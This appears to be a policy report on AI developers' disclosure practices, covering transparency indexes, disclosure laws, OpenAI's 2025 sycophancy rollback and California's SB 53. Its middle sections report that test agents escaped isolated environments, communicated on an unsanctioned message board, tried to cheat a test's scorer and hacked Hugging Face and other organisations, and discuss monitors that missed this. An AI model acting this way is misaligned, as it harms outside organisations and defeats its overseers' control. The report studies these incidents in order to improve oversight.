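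Participants' comments were generally positive, and one said the tool saved a great deal of time. Reuel and colleagues still plan to study systematically how well it works for readers. They may need to check whether people keep noticing the warnings, since a warning that applies to 96.5% of results does little to help anyone choose between them.

### Three model reports against STREAM

Reed and colleagues examined far fewer documents in far more depth: the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded each chemistry and biology benchmark in each report against STREAM, then recorded the best grade achieved on each criterion. Together, the reports satisfied 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight in full. No report satisfied any of the other seven.

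STREAM has 28 criteria, and the paper does not explain why the total here is 23. The most likely reason is that some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking. Counting each set of alternatives once gives 23.

No single report did as well as the combined figure suggests. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a laboratory benchmark OpenAI had rewritten, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Omissions like these would be easy to correct, since at least one competitor had already published the equivalent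 information.

The reason nobody met the other seven criteria is less clear. These criteria include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may not have thought of some of these, or may have feared helping attackers or competitors. However, OpenAI had published example questions in 2024 with the sensitive parts blacked out.

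Most tests had two graders, but only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report because time was short. All three discussed it in detail afterwards. They settled a few lasting disagreements by majority vote, sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. The sample is a bigger limitation than the grading. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report in spring 2025 was probably worse. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed and called for the same exercise on later models.

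### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. Only 14 of the 100 fall under capabilities, risks and safeguards, so a company's total is a poor measure of how openly it reports its evaluations.

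Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the rest by consensus, then sent the scores to the companies for comment. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The paper reports some scores inconsistently, such as 46 and 43 for Anthropic, so small gaps between companies mean little.

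The indicators on testing show where disclosure stops.

| What the company published | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Names of outside parties hired to assess risk | 5 |
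| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Wan and colleagues think that companies publish capability results because high scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk might help someone sue. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI are the four companies that earned a point for risk tests. Google did not, even though its Gemini 2.5 Pro report contained six chemistry and biology tests, possibly because the indicator requires results at the time of release. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers of the 12 sets of capability results could not judge how much contamination had inflated them.

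The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but these scores are hard to compare because most of the conditions changed between editions. In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which led companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Fourteen companies submitted reports that year. Only seven did in 2025, so the researchers prepared reports for the other six themselves. The 2025 edition also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same, and several of the others became stricter.

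Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. Comparing the same companies removes the effect of new companies but not of the new indicators. Individual disclosures give the clearest evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its provider of computing power, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Some companies therefore became less open, but the 17-point fall in the average doesn't reliably measure by how much.

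A company's score also depends on how much work it puts in. Companies that wrote their own reports scored, on average, about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers prepared. Some of the difference reflects greater openness. On six indicators based on something already public, such as a change log, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. But companies that took part could also publish facts that the researchers would never have found, such as how they organise their staff. Comments on the first round of scores raised the final scores by nearly 10 points on average. This work does give the public more information, so it doesn't simply distort the scores. But a low score may mean either that a company was secretive or that it had nobody free to answer the questions.

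A company can earn a point without making the information public. If it rents its computing power and doesn't know how much energy its training used, it can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. The Index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 paper as the current edition.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

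Scoring 13 companies for the Index took a year. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used software to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3. The software searches the web for information on each topic, then three language models label the coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label becomes the score. Safety evaluation and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, together make up 45% of the total. The paper describes 23 topics, but its table lists 36.

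By this method, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, although xAI shares last place in the Index with 14 points out of 100. Both scores could be accurate. The Index assessed xAI's Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documentation for the later Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. The Atlas gives these topics heavy weight, whereas about a third of the Index's points concern data, computing power and other resources, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing. The language models may also have scored too generously. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from their method.

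Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent with their human team on six companies. On average, the agent found information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which the team needed expert knowledge to filter out. Software is clearly useful for finding disclosures, but the experiment is a reason for caution about scores that no expert has checked.

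The Atlas also includes a survey of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The cards used 947 different section headings, including 97 for usage information. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and test metrics, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often without much detail. With so many headings, readers can struggle to find information even when a company has published it.

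### What companies commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

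The low marks are not surprising, since companies have had only a few years to develop these policies and the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best commitments found among the 12 would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, as with the three model reports. Many of the commitments are too vague for an outsider to check. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

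### The quality of tests and the use of disclosures

None of these scores measures the quality of a company's tests. IBM earned its point for risk evaluation in the Index partly by listing seven scores, between 0.81 and 0.87, on a test called ATTAQ that covers harms such as violence and deception. IBM stated that a high score is good but gave no baseline, at least in the passage that Wan and colleagues quote. It also labeled the results as those of Granite 3.0, although the Index assessed Granite 3.3. A company that kept excellent tests private would get no point on the same indicator. SaferAI's scores have a similar limit. Stelling and colleagues state that they assess whether a commitment is present but not its quality, and that a company's practice may differ from what it has written.

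There is even less evidence on whether anyone uses the information. Reuel and colleagues asked a small group of people what they needed but did not observe them making decisions. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 Index influenced the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, and that the 2024 edition led some companies to set up internal processes for reporting. These effects came from the Index itself and don't show that a model report helped a regulator or customer make a better decision. The strongest hint of demand is that the three top companies in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that business customers take on some of a model's risks and may ask harder questions, but Amazon, which they also class as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

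The counts may also miss disclosures that companies make in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses how well 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the assessment reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for practices such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents. The non-profit found uneven progress and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. If a company moved test details from a public report to a confidential government filing, its scores on most of these measures would fall, even though a regulator might know more.

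## How disclosed information leads to changes in risk management

Publishing a test result makes a model safer only if someone finds the result, understands it and acts on it, and the developer then changes something. Few researchers have checked whether this happens with AI. There is much more evidence from food, finance, health care and pollution, where American lawmakers have required disclosure for decades.

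### The chain from disclosure to lower risk

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) studied US rules that force companies and public bodies to publish standardised facts about their products or practices. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) calls this approach "targeted transparency". Each rule aims to reduce a particular risk or improve a particular service, unlike a general right to see government files, which serves openness as an end in itself.

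The simplest example Fung and colleagues give is restaurant grading in Los Angeles County. In the late 1990s the county began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Officials hoped that diners would avoid the dirtier restaurants and that the owners would clean up to win them back. Fung and colleagues call this sequence an "action cycle". A rule produces new information, users notice and weigh it, and some of them change what they do. The organisation that disclosed the information then notices the change, interprets it and responds.

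This cycle begins with a legal duty to produce the information. Much AI disclosure is voluntary and draws on a company's own tests, so for AI the chain has to start a step earlier. Five things must happen:

- Someone records the finding.
- The record reaches a person who could use it.
- That person understands it.
- That person does something differently as a result.
- The developer responds in a way that reduces the risk.

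Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure requirement before they publish anything. When Congress required American manufacturers to report their toxic pollution, some promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out, probably to protect their reputations. An AI company that knows it must publish a result might likewise fix a weakness first. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to confirm, because a problem fixed early leaves little evidence.

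Fung and colleagues also distinguish disclosure that changes behaviour from disclosure that changes it in the way policymakers intended. Congress required nutrition labels on packaged food in order to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. A shopper who uses the label to choose cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat has changed her behaviour, but not in the way Congress wanted. Something similar would happen in AI if a published safety score led a developer to train its model for that one test without reducing the underlying danger.

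Whether people use information depends on whether it helps them get what they want, they have it when deciding, and they understand it. The same is true of the organisation that has to respond. Car makers may take three or four years to act on a fall in sales of unsafe models, because designing a car takes that long. AI developers can change a model in days, so slow production is a weaker excuse for them.

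### Evidence from other fields

Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems by how far each had changed behaviour in the direction that policymakers intended.

| What organisations disclose | Rating | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Highly effective | Investors and analysts use the figures routinely, and managers watch how they react |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | Highly effective | Diners see a simple grade at the door, when they are choosing |
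| Mortgage lending by race, sex, income and area | Highly effective | Campaign groups used the data to press banks, and regulators considered it in merger decisions |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Many shoppers did not understand the labels or cared more about price and taste |
| Toxic pollution | Moderately effective | Regulators used the data, but home buyers and residents mostly did not |
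| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Workers understood only about 60% of the data sheets and had little choice of workplace |
| Medical errors and death rates | Ineffective | Few patients knew about the figures, and most relied on doctors, family and friends |
| Planned factory closures | Ineffective | Sixty days' notice did not create other jobs, and it often came too late to change the decision |

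The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the researchers acknowledge that the underlying studies vary. One of the best-known successes is now in doubt. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that restaurant grading had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more data and better methods, and the result did not hold up. They point to the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history, which hit the south of the state. If the outbreak raised illness there before grading began, cases would have fallen afterwards even without the grades.

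Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, defend their conclusion on the grounds that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. But they concede that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, which is the fairer comparison if the outbreak was regional. Studies of whether AI disclosure works could face the same difficulty. Researchers can often observe that people reacted to information, but showing that fewer people came to harm is much harder.

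In the mortgage and finance cases, specialists interpreted the data for everyone else. Reed and colleagues did the same for AI by comparing Google DeepMind's scores with those of human experts. Intermediaries can also misinterpret data. Journalists treated the weight of toxic chemicals that a factory released as a measure of danger, and their lists of the worst polluters encouraged companies to cut total weight, although some chemicals are far more harmful than others. A reader who treats a capability score as a measure of risk makes a similar mistake, and may push developers towards the wrong remedy.

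Partial disclosure can distort behaviour too. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing results for heart surgery, surgeons performed more operations on healthier patients, whose survival would improve the figures. Weil and colleagues add that disclosure rules become less useful if nobody updates them as markets and science change. A rule that named particular AI benchmarks would probably become outdated faster than most, since models can score near the maximum on a benchmark soon after its release.

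### What documentation does inside companies

Before a company can disclose information, its staff have to write it down and pass it on. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposals for documenting AI data, models and systems, and 22 studies of how people write or use such documents. It distinguishes documentation from transparency, because a company can keep excellent records that no outsider sees, or publish reports that omit what its records contain.

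They identify four ways documentation might improve governance and four kinds of obstacle. The table pairs each benefit with an observation from the studies they reviewed and a relevant obstacle.

| How documentation may help | What studies observed | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It tells later users what a model or dataset is for and where it may fail | In one study, many non-technical staff could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation | Companies rarely reward good documentation, so staff rush it |
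| It helps teams with different skills discuss risks | Many staff skim the documents and then ask questions in a meeting | A business that uses another company's model often cannot ask the people who built it |
| It prompts staff to think about ethical harms and act on them | Staff with a dataset's documentation raised more concerns unprompted, but still struggled to plan a response | Staff may lack the training to see a harm or the authority to prevent it |
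| It improves development generally, by preserving knowledge, preventing repeated mistakes and supporting audits | Staff made more errors when they had to document their work in a separate tool | Companies often keep documentation apart from the systems that staff use every day |

Winecoff and Bogen say there is little direct evidence linking documentation to better governance. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with evidence about their use. Most of the others included a completed example, which shows that the form is usable but not that it improves decisions. The researchers acknowledge that their review depends on their own interpretation of a sample they chose for its relevance, and they call for more research on general-purpose models.

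The evidence of failure is stronger. Staff who are short of time copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank. When they reconstruct decisions months later, they forget details and make mistakes. Many would like software to write the documentation, but it can't easily supply the reasons behind a decision, which matter most for assessing harm. People have to update those reasons by hand, so the information risk managers most need is also the most likely to be out of date.

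One study in the review found evaluation results in fewer than 30% of public model cards. Mamirov and colleagues reported a far higher share, probably because the samples and counting methods differed. A model card without results gives its readers no evaluation findings to use in managing risk.

Good records may still have no influence on decisions. In one company, staff who discussed how to label people in a dataset recognised that identities such as race are complex, but they couldn't change the company's decision to record race in a few fixed categories, because business demands took priority.

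### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced staff that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

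OpenAI published a short explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the same week, and a longer one on 2 May. The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually specific about why its checks had failed:

- Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, mostly looked good.
- In a small trial, users who received the new version seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users.
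- No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems.
- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to release it. The decision-makers knew of the warning but gave more weight to the positive numbers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and concluded that the testers had noticed something its measurements had missed.

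User feedback was probably also part of the cause. In training this update, OpenAI made new use of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a company that gives users more of what they rate highly can make its model worse. But feedback from everyday use after the release helped OpenAI notice the problem within days.

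OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is a documented effect. Most of the other changes in the May 2025 account were plans. OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also said it would announce small updates and their known limitations, after releasing this one with too little explanation. OpenAI could have made all these changes without publishing the account, but publication let outsiders check later releases against the list and gave other developers a reason to check their own tests for the same gap.

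### Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026

In July 2026 the model-sharing company Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) then announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was running an internal test of their hacking ability. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's first announcement, its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Anthropic's description of its own review.

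| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | That team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | OpenAI |
| 5 July | Security staff opened an incident after a system failure, made repairs and let testing resume | OpenAI's security team |
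| 10 to 13 July | Agents got into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI until the following week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its tests with the intrusion | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement, having notified Hugging Face | The public |
| 23 to 24 July | Anthropic searched its test records and found three incidents of its own | Anthropic |
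| 27 July | Anthropic notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations | Those organisations |
| 28 July | Hugging Face published a detailed report, and OpenAI added to its announcement | The public |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed its incidents | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups published full reports | The public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions the alert of 27 June and reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. Staff had noticed the messages in May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Testing resumed, and the agents soon found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI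 already had the information but had failed to get it to the people who needed it, so more thorough tests would not have fixed this.

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement is the clearest documented case of one developer's disclosure prompting another to act. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* both reported that the announcement led Anthropic to check its own logs. The dates are consistent with this, since Anthropic began its review two days after the announcement. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the company examined more than 141,000 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review,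 as soon as it found suspicious transcripts.

Anthropic was searching records of tests it had already run, but it had apparently lacked a sufficient reason to check them for this problem before. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July contained only preliminary findings, but they were enough to show a competitor what to look for. If OpenAI had waited to finish its investigation in late August, the three organisations might have learned of the breaches a month later. The halt to testing also reduced the immediate risk, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's later tests were safer.

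The first announcement was less useful to people who wanted to understand the incident. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report of 28 July with OpenAI's update of the same day, which had seven bullet points. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's report and promised a fuller account of its own. Other developers need an early notice and researchers need a full report later, so a company that publishes only one leaves one of these groups without the information it needs.

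The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had documented dozens of further incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. These incidents include behaviour other than breaking into outside systems, so the figure doesn't show how many other organisations had suffered a breach.

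### What outside researchers added

On 29 July OpenAI said that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess how its models had behaved, and that their work would inform its own technical report. The researchers write at the start of their report, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), that three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI set the period for study, and such terms of access matter for all work of this kind.

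Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the researchers' analysis was 91 pages long and that OpenAI had limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July. The analysis therefore did not cover the missed warnings of May and June. Outsiders could check much of what the agents did, but they still depended mainly on OpenAI to explain why it had responded late.

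Within that period, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gave more detail about the agents' reasons. It describes about 1,200 agents using a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the test's scoring program to accept their answers.

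OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own records. It found that the agents often kept going because they believed the scoring program also checked how they had found an answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The test designers may have included such tasks to leave room for stronger models. In response, OpenAI expanded training that rewards a model for recognising a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

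In the account it published on 26 August, OpenAI also described changes to its risk management. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The requirement applies whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). These monitors were not running on the tests that led to the incident. If a monitor raises a very serious alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to warnings and who may stop or restart a run.

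The evidence for the monitoring rule is better than for most such changes. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used its investigation of the incident to improve a monitor's ability to spot this type of behaviour, so this test is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in a new incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they had not acted effectively on earlier ones.

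It is harder to say how much of this followed from the outside researchers' work. OpenAI announced the changes the same day that METR and Redwood published, so it must have decided on most of them earlier. The outside assessment may have shaped OpenAI's understanding of the incident, as OpenAI said it would, but nothing public links either organisation's findings to a particular safeguard. Soon after the first disclosure, METR had proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. OpenAI's summary of its changes contains no standing commitment to do this.

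### When incidents change rules

Several disclosure laws in other fields followed a scandal or disaster. As Fung and colleagues recount, Congress required accurate food labels in 1906 after journalists exposed filthy meatpacking plants, and required regular accounts from listed companies after the stock market crash of 1929. The pollution reporting law followed a chemical accident that killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India.

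The pollution figures then led to stricter rules. Federal regulators had wanted tighter control of toxic chemicals for more than a decade but had lacked reliable data, so they used the new figures at once. The public made little lasting use of them. The people who acted already had both a reason to use the information and the power to change a rule. Even so, Fung and colleagues could not show that public health had improved, partly because some companies had changed only how they counted their pollution.

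There is not yet a comparable case in US federal law for the 2026 AI incidents. CNA reported in a 16 September explainer that lawmakers had been debating stronger controls since OpenAI's July disclosure. One bill would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and another proposal would require them to show they had taken reasonable precautions. But a company that discovered alarming behaviour in a test might still have no clear duty to tell the public, unless an existing rule, such as one on data breaches or harm to investors, covered the incident.

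The debate is a documented effect of the disclosures, and a new law is a plausible one. The firmest new rule after the Hugging Face incident was OpenAI's own monitoring requirement. A company can adopt such a rule much faster than a legislature can, but it can also drop the rule without anyone else's approval.

### What keeps a loop running

A company that responds well to one crisis may still miss the next warning. Fung and colleagues recommend reviewing disclosure systems regularly because many of their faults appear only in use. For AI, four practices would make it easier to keep acting on new information. Their benefits are mostly plausible rather than proven, although the incidents above show what can happen without these practices.

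The first is to publish reports in dated versions. OpenAI added notes on 28 and 29 July and 26 August to the top of its original announcement and left the earlier text below. Readers can see that it first described one of the models as "pre-release" and later explained that this was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. If OpenAI had replaced the text, anyone who had relied on the first version would have been unable to see the correction. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that even the date of the last update helps readers judge how far to trust a document, since the model may have changed after that date.

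Companies also need to state in advance what will trigger an update or a new test. Otherwise staff have to argue for one each time, usually when they are busy with a launch. Suitable triggers might include a significant change to the model, an incident at the company or at a competitor, or benchmark scores that have stopped rising. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works this way, since staff must act unless they can show that the alert is false. Some triggers can be automatic. For example, software can schedule a review when staff record a risk in a fixed category. Winecoff and Bogen warn that fixed categories can oversimplify a risk and prompt the wrong response, so someone should be able to override them.

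Every finding needs a named owner with the authority to act on it. A compliance team that discovers a problem usually can't change a product's code, and the engineers who can may never read the team's report. As far as the published account shows, the May observations at OpenAI had no owner who could connect them with the July incident. Having an owner at the developer matters even more for findings from outside, because the customer or researcher who reported them can't follow them through the company.

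Finally, companies need records that link each finding to the change it caused and to a later check on that change. OpenAI's two accounts contain enough information to draft such a record for four findings.

| Finding | Change | Status when OpenAI reported it | Published evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch test measured sycophancy (2025) | Add such tests to the launch process | Under way | None in the account |
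| Good numbers outweighed testers' doubts (2025) | Let behaviour problems block a launch | Promised | None in the account |
| Monitors were not running on the tests (2026) | Require monitoring for capable models that use tools in training and evaluation | In force | A retrospective check on the same incident |
| Early warnings did not reach the right leaders (2026) | Write clearer rules on escalation, and page staff automatically | Rules in progress, paging in place | None in the account |

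OpenAI did not name an owner for any of these changes, though it may well have assigned owners internally. A public version of the record could leave out names and any details that might help an attacker. It would still need the date of each finding, the change made and the result of a later test, because readers learn little from a promise to add a test until they can see whether the next model took it.

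## What developers disclose to governments

Outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI's new safeguards work have to wait for the company to publish evidence. A government may not have to, because its laws may let it order a company to hand over records, fine it for misleading statements or keep a model off the market.

### What governments can do with information

A government's power to compel disclosure, which customers lack, matters most when a company has reasons to stay quiet. In October 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to provide information. On 16 November, Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times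 during testing. These are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks, and OpenAI may have volunteered the number before the subpoena arrived.

If every developer has to send an agency the same kind of document, the agency can also compare companies and notice when one tests less or accepts more risk than the others. Researchers already do this with public reports, but only for the details that companies choose to publish.

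Developers can also show governments their results before the public sees them, which is usually in a model report on the day of release. Officials who see the results a few weeks earlier can ask for another test, or delay the release if the law allows it.

Developers can also show officials details that would help an attacker or a competitor, provided the law keeps those details confidential. Companies may then be more candid, but outsiders can't check whether officials read the documents or acted on them.

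Four arrangements give governments different amounts of this power.

| Arrangement | Status in mid-November 2026 | Government recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |
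| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026, voluntary for companies | A group led by the National Security Agency |

### Who SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That much computing would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. The count includes later fine-tuning. A company falls under the act once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, even if it never finishes.

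The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, reported estimates that only a few models had passed the computing threshold by October 2025.

Computing power is easy to measure, and a company can know its legal position before training begins. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing, and that a company can keep a model just under the threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computing used for fine-tuning. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, though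 it can't change them itself.

### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

| Information | Who must provide it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Yearly review, with changes and reasons published within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
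| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public | By release |
| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
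| Critical safety incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

The release documents required by SB 53 add little work for a company that already publishes model reports, since a system card with the required contents meets the requirement. The act also asks for only modest detail. A company does not have to give the number of questions in a test, the scores of human experts or the methods of elicitation, so a report could comply and still leave readers unable to interpret its results.

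The safety framework has more legal force. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using them internally. A large developer must then follow its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Promises that were voluntary are now legally binding, but the company still writes them. SB 53 gives companies a new reason to keep the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised, because a precise commitment is easier to break.

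Companies may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security or public safety. They must explain what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

The reports on internal use and incidents go only to the state, which exempts them from public records requests. The summaries of internal use are more unusual, because outsiders know little about how companies use models before release. However, the act doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be. A company has to summarise its assessments, and its own framework largely determines what those are.

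Two further rules help the state judge whether the documents are true. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may take serious concerns directly to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. The act doesn't protect an engineer on another team who notices the same problem, although California's general whistleblower law may.

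Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the act if they don't.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, moved assessments of internal use from public to confidential reporting, and, in a change that became important within a year, narrowed the definition of an incident to events that cause harm.

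### Incidents below SB 53's threshold

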